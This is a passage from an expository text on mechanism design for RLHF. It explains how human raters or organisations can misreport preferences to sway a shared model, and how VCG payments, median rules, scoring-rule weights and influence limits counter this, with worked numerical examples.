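Now take a group whose true utility for each response is u(y). Its expected utility V is the sum of π(y) × u(y) over all responses. Suppose the group raises its reported reward for y by a tiny amount δ. The probability of y rises by π(y) × [1 − π(y)] × δ/λ, and the probability of every other response z falls by π(z) × π(y) × δ/λ. If we multiply each change by the group's utility for that response and add everything up, V changes by

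π(y) × [u(y) − V] × δ/λ.

The group therefore gains by raising its reward for any response it likes better than its current average utility, V, and by lowering its reward for any response it likes less. Raising the reward for y moves V towards u(y) but never past it, so if a small increase helps, a further increase helps too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's best report gives 1 to every response worth more than the V that results from that report, and 0 to every response worth less.

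Strategic approval voters also use a cutoff like this, but theirs depends on which contests are likely to be close, while the cutoff here depends on what the trained model would produce. A voter in a large election hardly ever changes the winner, but any change in a group's rewards shifts the model's probabilities at least slightly.

### Two groups and three responses

Let the starting model produce responses A, B and C equally often, and let λ be 0.5. Group 1 has utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and group 2 has utilities of 0, 1 and 0.

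| Group 1 reports | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Group 1's utility | Group 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.22 |

With honest reports, group 1 gets 0.67 on average, more than the 0.6 it gets from B, so it gains by claiming that B is worthless. This raises its utility by 0.08 and lowers group 2's by about 0.28. Group 2 can't retaliate because its honest report is already at the ends of the scale.

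The strength of the penalty affects both how much group 1 can gain and which way it should lie.

| λ | Group 1's utility if honest | Its best score for B | Its utility with that score | Change for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.601 | 0 | 0.800 | 1.00 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.671 | 0 | 0.749 | 0.75 to 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.569 | 1 | 0.570 | 0.38 to 0.40 |

With a weak penalty (a small λ), the model nearly always produces the response with the highest total, and group 1's lie turns a certain win for B into a tie between A and B. With a very strong penalty, the model stays close to its starting point, and group 1's average falls below 0.6. Group 1 should then overstate its liking for B, but it gains almost nothing by doing so, and group 2 benefits too. A developer could make lying nearly pointless by setting λ very high, but the model would then learn little from the groups. Averaging the two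 groups' rewards instead of adding them has the same effect as doubling λ.

Group 1 needs some idea of what group 2 will report, since it has to know whether B is above or below its eventual average. If λ is close to zero and group 1 is unsure what the others will report, a middle score can be best, as in Smith's examples of small elections.

### When honesty is optimal without payments

Sun and colleagues consider two ways of rescaling. One makes each group's rewards add up to 1 over all possible responses, and the other makes each group's highest reward equal to 1. Rewards can't be negative in either case, but the lowest reward doesn't have to be 0.

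Sun and colleagues prove that a group can always gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, if it isn't indifferent between all the responses and its lowest reward is above 0. If the highest reward has to be 1, the group reports a lower reward for its least favourite response, so the model produces that response less often and all the others more often. If the rewards have to add up to 1, the group also adds the amount it took away to the reward it reports for its favourite.

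A second theorem covers groups whose lowest reward is already 0. It applies to a wide range of penalties and uses a quantity that, for the KL penalty, simplifies to [u(y) − V]/λ, the expression derived above without its factor π(y). When the highest reward has to be 1, honesty can be optimal only if every response that the group values between 0 and 1 has a value of exactly V. That would be a coincidence unless the group, like group 2, has no such responses. When rewards must add up to 1, the theorem has extra conditions, which Sun and colleagues argue usually hold.

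Making rewards add up to 1 also penalises a group for liking several responses. Group 1's honest rewards become 0.625, 0.375 and 0, while group 2 still gives B a full point. Group 1's utility falls to 0.64 if it is honest, but it can still get 0.75 by claiming to like only A, so its incentive to misreport is larger than with the 0–1 scale.

### Charging for harm to the others

To restore honest reporting, Sun and colleagues charge each group for the harm it does to the others. The developer trains another model without that group, adds up the other groups' reported utilities under that model, and subtracts the KL penalty. The group pays the amount by which this total exceeds the same total for the shared model. Economists call these Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, after three authors who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973.

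In the example, group 1 pays 0.04 if it is honest, which leaves it with 0.63. If it claims that B is worthless, it pays 0.21 and keeps only 0.54.

Honesty is group 1's best choice whatever the numbers are. After paying, group 1 is left with its own true utility plus the others' reported utilities, minus the KL penalty and minus an amount that its report can't affect. If group 1 reports its true rewards, the developer picks the model that maximises this sum. Any other report leaves group 1 with the same amount or less, whether or not the other groups are honest.

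Group 2 pays much more, although it reported truthfully. Without group 2, the model would produce A 63% of the time, and group 1's utility would be 0.80 instead of 0.67. Group 2's payment of 0.23 consists of 0.13 for group 1's loss and 0.10 for moving the model further from its starting point.

After these payments the two groups keep 1.14 between them, less than the 1.22 they would have had if the developer had charged nothing and group 1 had lied. The developer can put the money towards the cost of training, which the groups have to share in any case. But group 1 would prefer the system without payments.

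Sun and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, any two payment rules that make honest reporting a group's best strategy differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. The developer therefore can't freely choose a lower charge. It could give every group a fixed discount, but would then sometimes have to pay a group for taking part.

The proof also assumes that the developer adds up utilities, so it doesn't cover methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, and that a single strategic rater can make another method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

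### Extra training runs and imperfect measurements

With ten groups, the developer needs eleven training runs: one for the shared model and one without each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that require less training. The developer can look for the best alternative among the checkpoints saved while training the shared model. This needs no further training, but a group's report affects the checkpoints, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The developer can instead start a training run without each group and stop it early. This keeps honesty optimal, but an unfinished model may serve the other groups worse than the shared model does, and the developer would then owe the excluded group money.

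Measurement errors weaken the guarantee only gradually. If errors can change each reward by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε in total by misreporting. For ten members and an error of 0.01, that is 0.2, or 0.02 per member. Sun and colleagues expect groups to be honest if finding a profitable lie would take more effort than the gain is worth.

### Experiments with Llama-2 7B

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Meta's Llama-2 7B. In one task, group 1 wanted harmless answers and group 2 wanted funny ones. In the other task, one group wanted summaries faithful to the original and the second wanted summaries that scored well on general quality. The two groups had ten members in total, split 3 to 7, 5 to 5 or 7 to 3.

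The researchers trained one model on each reward and blended the two models' weights in different proportions, because training a new model for every possible report would have taken a lot of compute. For each set of reports, they chose the blend with the highest objective value.

Group 1 tried two kinds of lie, claiming more members than it had and submitting an exaggerated reward function, such as twice its own rewards minus the other group's. This exaggeration requires knowing what the other group wants. Both lies could get group 1 a model it preferred, but once it had to pay, no lie left it better off than reporting honestly.

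Another simulation had three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, who valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The next table shows what happened when the first group overstated its size.

| Claimed size | Value to the group | Payment | Left after payment | Value to all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
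| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without payments, if the group had tripled its claimed size, it would have got nearly four times as much, and the other two groups would have got nothing. A small overstatement had no effect because the developer was choosing from a limited set of models.

The groups in these experiments are reward models with made-up sizes, and the researchers chose their lies. So the results confirm that the incentive to lie exists and the remedy works in models of this kind, as the theory predicts, but we can't use them to estimate how often real organisations would lie. A real developer could also check a hospital's size against its staff list, which is easier than checking how much it values humour.

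### Charging individual raters

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of payment to individual raters. Each rater divides 100% between the possible answers to show how much they like each one, and the developer pools these percentages. Raters want the pooled result to match their own opinion as closely as possible. Someone who favours an answer by 60% to 40% would be unhappy if the pooled result gave it 100%, while group 1 in the earlier example would be delighted if the model always produced A.

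These raters can still gain by exaggerating. In Park and colleagues' example, one rater favours the first answer by 60% to 40%, and all the others favour the second by 80% to 20%. The pooling rule takes the lowest percentage anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets 20/(20 + 40), or 33%. If the lone rater instead reports about 87% to 13%, the first answer gets 60%, which matches that rater's true preference.

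This works no matter how many people disagree, because the rule depends only on the lowest percentages. With ten raters and an ordinary average, the lone rater could raise the first answer's share only from 24% to 28%.

Park and colleagues charge each rater according to how much further they move the pooled result from everyone else's opinions, and prove that honesty is then always a best strategy. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a large AI company could deduct it from raters' pay. Their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts tested ways of learning and combining different people's reward functions, but did not test the charge.

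### Reducing the weight of inaccurate raters

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments bring complicated billing and that the existing proposals collect feedback only once. They use influence as the reward for honesty instead. In each round of training, raters state the probability that one response is better than another. The developer later learns from customers' experience which one really was better, and multiplies each rater's weight by

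1 − α × (reported probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α sets how harsh the rule is.

Suppose a rater thinks the first response has a 60% chance of being better. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 1, it is 0.4. Reporting 0.6 gives the lowest expected error, so a rater who wants as much weight as possible does best to report honestly. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If her 60% estimate is right in every round, her expected final weight is about seven times what it would be if she always reported 1.

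Squaring the error is essential. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a cruder rule that gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for any larger error. Under that rule, the same rater expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6, but 0.6 if she exaggerates to 0.8.

They also prove that their own rule eventually does nearly as well as trusting the most accurate rater from the start. With five raters, its extra squared error per round is at most about 0.27 after 100 rounds, which is a weak guarantee, and 0.027 after 10,000.

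The 2024 paper tested the rule on randomly generated opinions and outcomes. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan also used it to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy. They extended the method to cases where only one person reports each round and to checks that are sometimes wrong. If 5% of the checks are wrong, a worker who is 90% sure does best to report 86%.

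The rule has two weaknesses as a remedy for exaggeration. Hao and Duan assume that raters want weight for its own sake, but a strategic rater wants it so she can change particular results. She could report honestly for months and then exaggerate on the one question she cares about. With α at 0.12, a single lie reduces her weight by at most 12%.

The rule also needs a correct answer to compare reports with. Hao and Duan's 2026 examples include traffic reports, which a platform can check against road sensors, but they say that general crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk lack such checks. A developer who asks raters how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness never learns a correct answer. If the developer used customers' majority opinion instead, raters who spoke for a minority would lose influence for being honest. Hao and Duan similarly say that methods that infer the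 truth from raters' own answers reward people for siding with the majority.

### Payments based on comparisons

Few people could write down a reward function, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) calculates payments from choices between two options. Its example is an electricity grid that pays households to change when they run appliances. A household may not know its cost of doing laundry at night, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers. The grid operator asks each household K such questions, estimates the household's costs with the Bradley–Terry model, and calculates VCG payments from the estimates.

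The estimates contain errors, so a household may still gain a little by lying. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this gain stays below a limit roughly proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves the limit. They tested the method on a simulated electricity market, not on language models. They also assume that the operator knows how consistently each household answers. Without that knowledge, a household's bill would depend partly on how carefully it read the questions.

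Other payment schemes need no correct answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to an older family called peer prediction, in which a rater's pay depends on how their answer relates to other people's answers. These schemes can make honesty profitable for raters motivated by money, but a partisan who wants to change how a chatbot talks about elections may be willing to lose the bonus.

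### Who can pay, and who loses

Charging is most practical when a few organisations with their own budgets share a model, as the hospitals do. The developer can bill each one, and may be able to afford a dozen extra training runs if the model is small. With thousands of annotators, the developer would need thousands of extra runs, and one person's effect on the model would often be too small to distinguish from the randomness of training.

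The developer can deduct the charge from paid annotators' wages instead of billing them. A fixed wage doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, because it doesn't depend on what annotators report. Ordinary users have no wage to deduct from. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on annotator incentives typically assumes contracted professionals, and proposes filtering and weighting users' feedback by its estimated quality instead.

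Even among organisations, the charge works as intended only if the developer knows what the rewards are worth in money. Sun and colleagues subtract payments directly from rescaled rewards, which assumes that a reward of 1 is worth the same sum to everyone. If the developer sets this sum at $1,000, for example, group 1 pays $44 for reporting honestly and $209 for claiming that B is worthless.

If group 1 is rich, and a reward of 1 is really worth $3,000 to it, the lie gains it $233 and raises its payment by only $165, so it will lie to get extra influence. If group 1 is poor, and a reward of 1 is worth only $400 to it, reporting honestly leaves it with $224 after the payment. It can do better by reporting the same reward for all three responses. It then has no influence and pays nothing, but the model trained for group 2 is still worth $231 to it.

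Organisations can also lower their bills by splitting up. If group 2 registers as two groups with half its weight each, the model stays the same, but each half pays 0.05. Together they pay 0.11 instead of 0.23, because the developer calculates the harm done by each half as if the other half were still present.

The developer could drop the rescaling and let groups state their rewards in dollars. If the bills were accurate, the rich group would have no reason to lie and the poor group would have no reason to withdraw. But a hospital with three times the budget could count for three times as much, even if it cared no more about the answers.

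## Medians in place of averages

A developer who can't charge people for exaggerating can take the median of their reports, the middle one when the reports are sorted. This works best when people are choosing a number. Suppose five people decide how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 (answer everything) to 10 (always refer the user to a doctor). Their ideal levels are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, and each wants the result as close to their own ideal as possible.

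### Overshooting an average

If the developer takes the average, honest reports give 4.2. The person who wants 9 can raise the result to 4.4 by writing 10, and the person who wants 2 can lower it to 3.8 by writing 0. When everyone reasons like this, the reports end up at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the result is 4. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own report. The three people who want less than 4 have already written 0, and the person who wants 9 has already written 10. The fifth person wants exactly 4 and gets it only by writing 10.

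*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that averaging has only one equilibrium result if each person has a single ideal and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. At equilibrium, no group can make all its members better off by changing their reports together. The equilibrium result is the median of the five people's ideals and four extra numbers. The extra numbers are the averages that would result if one, two, three or four people reported 10 and the rest reported 0, which are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Adding them to the ideals of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 gives the list 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8, 9, whose median is 4.

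In a large group, nearly everyone writes 0 or 10. If we shrink the scale to run from 0 to 1, the result y is then the share of people whose ideal is above y. This limits how far exaggeration can move the result from the honest average μ. A share y of the people have ideals of at least y, so μ is at least y². The others have ideals of at most y, so μ is at most y + (1 − y) × y. Rearranging gives

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

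The next table converts these limits back to the scale from 0 to 10 and compares them with the possible values of the median ideal.

| Average of the ideals | Average report if everyone exaggerates | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 3.2 | 0 to 2 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 5 | 2.9 to 7.1 | 0 to 10 |

If the ideals average 5, exaggeration can move the result by at most 2.1 points, while the median could be anywhere on the scale. Suppose 55 people want 10 and 45 want 0. The average is 5.5 and the median is 10, and nobody can exaggerate because everyone's ideal is already at one end. Averaging loses this advantage over the median when most ideals are near one end, because people with ideals closer to the middle then have more room to overshoot. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, 60% of people have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other 40% want exactly 4. The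 honest average is 2.8 and the median is about 3.3, but exaggeration raises the average to 4.

Some tax systems work like a vote decided by averaging. French firms must pay a training tax but can choose which schools receive it, so each school's share is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much tax they pay. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one school. The theory predicts this, although firms may also do it to save paperwork. Renault and Trannoy also cite a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people did not misreport strongly, and the results fell between those expected from honest and from fully strategic reports.

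### Why overshooting can't help with a median

The median of the five ideals is 3. If the person who wants 9 writes 10 instead, the median is still 3, because 9 was already above it. Likewise, the person who wants 2 gains nothing by writing 0. Either could move the median only by reporting a number on the other side of it. If the person who wants 2 wrote 5, for example, the median would rise to 4, farther from what that person wants. Giving one's true ideal is therefore a best strategy whatever the others report.

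This argument requires everyone to have a single ideal. Someone who thinks a half-cautious chatbot is the worst kind might prefer both 0 and 10 to 5. If that person's favourite is 10 but 10 is out of reach, writing 0 might be better than writing 10.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the ordinary median is one of a family of strategyproof rules. Renault and Trannoy state the theorem for rules that use only people's ideals, treat everyone equally, and never choose a result when another would be better for everyone. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it takes the median of the n ideals and n − 1 numbers that the organiser fixed beforehand. If half of those numbers are 0 and half are 10, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median.

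If the organiser instead spaces the numbers evenly, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 for five people, the result is the same as when everyone exaggerates under averaging. The five people in the example get a level of 4 either way, but with Moulin's rule they can write their true ideals. With 99 evenly spaced numbers, the group of 55 and 45 gets the compromise of 5.5. The organiser can therefore get compromises without giving anyone a reason to lie, but can't always get the average of people's true ideals.

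Whether the average of honest ratings would be better than the median depends on how quickly people's losses grow with distance from their ideals. The median always gives the smallest total distance, which is 8 in our example, compared with 9.6 for the average. If losses grow with the square of the distance, so that a miss of two points is four times as bad as a miss of one, the average gives the smallest total loss, 30.8 compared with 38 for the median. The person who wants 9 then loses much more than the others from a result of 3, and the median does not reflect this.

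### Majority judgment

In Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's voting system, majority judgment, voters give each candidate a grade such as "excellent", "good" or "bad", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If candidates tie, the system compares how many voters graded each one above and below the shared median.

Most voters care about who wins, which can give them a reason to exaggerate even when each candidate's score is the median grade. They would have no reason to if they only wanted each candidate to get the grade they think is right. In this example, five voters grade two candidates from 0 to 10.

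| Voter | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 6 |

B wins, and Voter 1, who strongly prefers A, can't change that, because raising A's 9 or lowering B's 2 leaves both medians unchanged. Voter 5 barely prefers A, yet can make A win by raising A's grade from 4 to 10, which raises A's median to 8. Voter 2 can also make A win, by lowering B's grade from 6 to 0.

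Suppose candidate B beats candidate A under majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade. In general, a voter who prefers A can raise A's median or lower B's, but never both. A voter can raise A's median only if their grade for A is no higher than that median, which is below B's. Their grade for B is lower still, so it is already below B's median and lowering it further has no effect. Under an additive rule, the same voter could both raise A's total and lower B's. Majority judgment therefore gives fewer voters a way to exaggerate, but it can't be strategyproof, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it once there are three candidates.

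Honest voting can also produce strange results. Suppose 50 people rate A at 100 and B at 52, another 50 rate A at 49 and B at 0, and one person rates A at 50 and B at 51. The medians are 50 for A and 51 for B, so B wins, although 100 of the 101 people rate A at least 48 points higher. One person who gave A a 49 could correct this result by exaggerating the rating to 100, which would make A win.

### What a median ignores

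Suppose five people state how much a proposed change would help or harm them, and their true answers are −1, −1, −1, +10 and +10. The mean is 3.4, so the change increases social welfare. The median is −1, so a median rule rejects it, and would still reject it if the two people in favour gained 10,000 each.

A median resists exaggeration because it counts a +10 only as a rating above the middle one, while an average counts it in full. The median treats an honest +10 the same way, so it also ignores how strongly sincere people feel.

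### One labeler against the rest

Reward functions contain many numbers, and labelers usually reveal them only through comparisons. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues study whether medians can keep labelers honest in this setting. As in the linear models described earlier, each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Strategic labelers answer the comparisons as if their weights were different.

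The paper first shows how adding up estimated rewards can go wrong. Its example has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response A has 1/2 of each, while response B has 3/4 of detail and no warmth. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 3/4, and each labeler gets a reward of 1/2. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth by reporting a weight of −1, the reported weights on warmth cancel out and B wins. The first labeler then gets 3/4 and the second gets 0.

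Rescaling wouldn't prevent this. If the developer shrinks everyone's list of weights to length 1, the liar's weights become 0.71 and −0.71, and B still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which favours the worst-off labeler. Suppose the second labeler instead values detail and warmth at 1/2 each. If both labelers report honestly, A wins because it gives each of them 1/2, while B gives the second only 3/8. If the first labeler claims to dislike warmth, A appears to give that labeler nothing, so the developer switches to B, even though A really gives that labeler 1/2.

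A second example, with numbers filled in here, shows how much damage one person can do. There are three features, and each of eleven labelers cares about only one of them, with a weight of 1. Ten care about the first feature, one cares about the second, and nobody cares about the third. The developer doesn't allow any vector of weights to have a length greater than 10.

| | Response A | Response B |
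|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Second feature | 0 | 0.01 |
| Third feature | 0 | 0.99995 |
| True total reward | 9.999 | 0.01 |
| Reported total if the eleventh labeler lies | 9.999 | 9.9995 |

The liar claims a weight of 10 on the third feature and 0 on the others. B then wins, so the liar gains 0.01 and everyone else loses nearly all their welfare. Average welfare falls from 0.909 to 0.0009, and we can bring it as close to zero as we like by making B's second feature smaller.

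The limit of 10 doesn't help because honest labelers use only a tenth of it, so one person who uses all of it counts as much as ten honest labelers. Rescaling every list to the same length would prevent this, but not the smaller lie about warmth.

### Why honesty can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible social welfare. They treat training as an election. If each response has its own feature, a labeler's weights can express any utilities for the responses. A strategyproof training method is then a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must be a dictatorship, unless fewer than three responses can ever win.

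Suppose one of ten labelers is a dictator, meaning that their favourite response always wins. The dictator values their favourite at 1 and their second choice at 0.99. The other nine value the dictator's second choice at 1 and the favourite at almost nothing. The favourite wins with a total of about 1, although the second choice would have given 9.99. If instead only two responses can ever win, everyone might value both at close to zero.

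For methods that use chance, the proof covers only mixtures of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed responses. It omits some strategyproof lotteries, such as picking a labeler at random and tossing a coin to choose between that person's two top-ranked responses, but a simpler argument gives the same limit.

Suppose each of ten labelers wants a different response and values all the others at zero. At least one labeler's favourite has no more than a 10% chance of winning. If that labeler's utilities were 1,000 times larger, their choices between lotteries would stay the same, so a strategyproof method couldn't give their favourite a better chance. The expected total utility would then be at most about 101, while the best response would have a total of 1,000.

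Picking one of the k labelers at random and using that person's favourite response achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the highest possible total value, if no response has a negative value for anyone. To guarantee more, a developer has to restrict the situations that can arise.

### The pessimistic median

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. For each labeler, estimate the weights that best explain that person's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
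2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the labeler's true weights. The region is larger if the labeler answered few comparisons, and wider in directions that the comparisons say little about.
3. Choose one list of weights from each labeler's region and take the median of each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible choice to get a set of possible medians.
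4. Score each way the model could behave by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Train the model to behave in the way that has the highest score.

The fourth step makes the method pessimistic. If the possible medians for a feature such as humour run from −0.1 to 0.5, the developer can't be sure that the typical labeler likes humour. Any humour could then be harmful, and so could its opposite, so leaving the feature at zero is the safest choice in the worst case.

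To prove that labelers have little reason to lie, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can set each feature's average level independently of the others. The possible combinations of levels then form a rectangle, or a hyperrectangle if there are more than two features. The best model turns each feature fully up if its median weight is positive and fully down if negative, so training amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A labeler who likes humour can support it only by reporting a positive weight, and the size of that weight makes no difference.

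If the developer could read people's weights directly, honesty would be exactly optimal. Because the developer has to estimate them from n comparisons per labeler, a lie may still help. With high probability, the gain is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit. The factor κ is small only if the labeler's comparisons provide information about every way the model might end up behaving, because a lie could lead to any of them.

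Labelers may still overstate weights without changing their signs. If people who like humour claim to love it, the whole range of possible medians may rise above zero, and the model will then use humour instead of avoiding it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their welfare guarantee holds even if labelers exaggerate this way.

In that guarantee, the loss of average welfare has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of labelers, so it shrinks as labelers are added. The second comes from estimation errors and is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeler answers. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

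The first part depends on a lemma that the median is close to the mean in a large sample. This is true of symmetric populations, but not of skewed ones. If 60% of labelers give humour a weight of −1 and the other 40% give it +10, the median stays at −1 and the mean at 3.4, however many labelers there are. The model then minimizes humour when it should maximize it. The method approaches the best possible model only if each feature's mean and median weights have the same sign, a condition similar to the one Pivato needed for majority voting.

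### When features trade off

The hyperrectangle assumption lets the method avoid the 1/k limit. In the election used to prove that limit, producing one response more often means producing the others less often, so the model can't increase all the features at once. Real chatbots face trade-offs too. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, points out that a very helpful response may necessarily involve some risk of harm, which makes it difficult to vote on helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

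Without the assumption, medians can reward lying even if the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Suppose the model can give only two responses. Response A scores 1/2 on helpfulness and 1/2 on caution, while response B scores 3/4 on helpfulness and 0 on caution.

| Labeler | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on caution | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
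| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Median weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, A wins. The first labeler values caution but prefers B because B is more helpful. If this labeler claims not to care about caution at all, the median weight on caution falls to 0.1. A's value under the median weights drops to 0.30, and B wins. The labeler gains 0.05, while the total value for all three labelers falls from 1.65 to 1.425.

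When caution and helpfulness are independent, a labeler who likes caution has no reason to vote against it. But if more caution means less helpfulness, the labeler's choice depends on the ratio of the two weights, and taking the median of each weight separately no longer protects that ratio from strategic misreporting.

### Voting on each answer

Wojtowicz and colleagues (2026) hold a vote on each query, a choice between two responses to the same prompt, rather than on each feature. The developer uses each person's weights only to work out which response that person would choose. Under their voting rules, more support for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it, and the model always chooses a response that everyone supports. These rules are strategyproof because a vote affects only its own query, and each person's total welfare is the sum of the effects on all queries.

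This approach doesn't require features to vary independently, but it assumes that the features capture people's preferences and that the developer knows which queries users will ask. It also starts from people's reported weights, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with the errors in estimating them.

One such rule picks a random person for each query and gives the answer that person would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can replace this lottery with a single model that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other. The model can give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

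They also prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons gives everyone the same expected welfare as a random labeler answering each query, if the training queries match the ones users ask. If honest labelers always choose the response they prefer, this makes RLHF strategyproof. In the earlier example, eight annotators helped B win by falsely claiming that C was better than A, because the developer used only the response with the highest score. Here the model chooses between two responses at a time and sometimes gives the less popular one, so the same lie makes it give C more often in place of A, which the liar prefers.

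The result is weaker if honest labelers waver, because they can then gain influence by always picking the response they slightly prefer.

Ignoring the strength of preferences has the same drawback here as it did with the median. Suppose the earlier values of −1, −1, −1, +10 and +10 are five people's gains from getting response X instead of response Y. The table shows total welfare relative to choosing between the responses by coin toss.

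| Rule | Chance of X | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of honest values | 100% | +8.5 |
| Random person decides | 40% | −1.7 |
| Majority vote | 0% | −8.5 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting a random person decide can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people care a great deal and the overwhelming majority mildly disagree with them. In that case, letting a random person decide is still better than majority rule because the minority sometimes gets its way, but a coin toss between the options would be better than either.

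In four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, letting a random person decide lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength, so ignoring strength seldom changed the answer.

This is encouraging, but the researchers inferred the strength of people's preferences from how consistently they chose, and consistency is a poor measure of strength. If a small group had much more at stake than its choices showed, the estimated loss would be too low.

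Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximising total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a chosen minimum. In the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, ordinary RLHF, the strategyproof rule and simply maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Setting a minimum prevents this but lowers average welfare. However, the developer would again be adding up reported utilities, so people could gain by exaggerating.

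### Limiting each person's pull

A developer who doesn't need complete honesty can instead limit how far any one person can move a score. One way to do this is to choose the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + … + |z − xₙ|,

where the x's are people's reports and L is a number that the developer chooses. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and each of the others pulls it towards one person's report with a constant force. Unless the score coincides with someone's report, it equals L times the number of reports above it minus the number below it. With L at 0.1 and reports of −1, −1, −1, +10 and +10, the score is −0.1. Adding or removing one person can change it by at most 0.1, no matter what that person writes.

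This rule belongs to the same family as Moulin's. It gives the result that strategic people would reach by averaging on a scale from −nL to nL, but they don't have to overshoot to get it. The result still doesn't depend on how much more than 1 the two people in favour stand to gain.

Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos to decide which ones to recommend, limits each contributor's influence. *Tournesol* (2021) describes the original design, which learns each contributor's score for a video and the video's global score at the same time. *Solidago* (2022) describes a later version in which each contributor can move a video's global score by at most L times that contributor's voting right, which is never more than 1. The website then converts the global score s to a displayed score of 100 × s/√(1 + s²) and recommends only videos whose displayed score is at least 20.

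With L at 0.1, two enthusiastic contributors can raise a video to 19.6 at most, so a recommendation needs at least three. The same formula gives a minimum of five with L at 0.05 and two with L at 0.2. A lower limit protects better against a few fanatics but makes it harder for a good video with a small audience to be recommended. The limit applies to each account, so one person with three accounts, each with full voting rights, could get a video recommended.

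*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves a similar limit for a method that learns scores from comparisons and ratings together. Adding or removing one judgement can change the scores by at most a fixed amount. The developer can reduce this amount by pulling the scores more strongly towards their starting values, but the scores then fit the data less well. Because the limit applies to each judgement rather than each person, someone who submits a hundred comparisons could have up to a hundred times the influence of someone who submits one. A developer who wants people to count equally also has to limit how much each person can submit.
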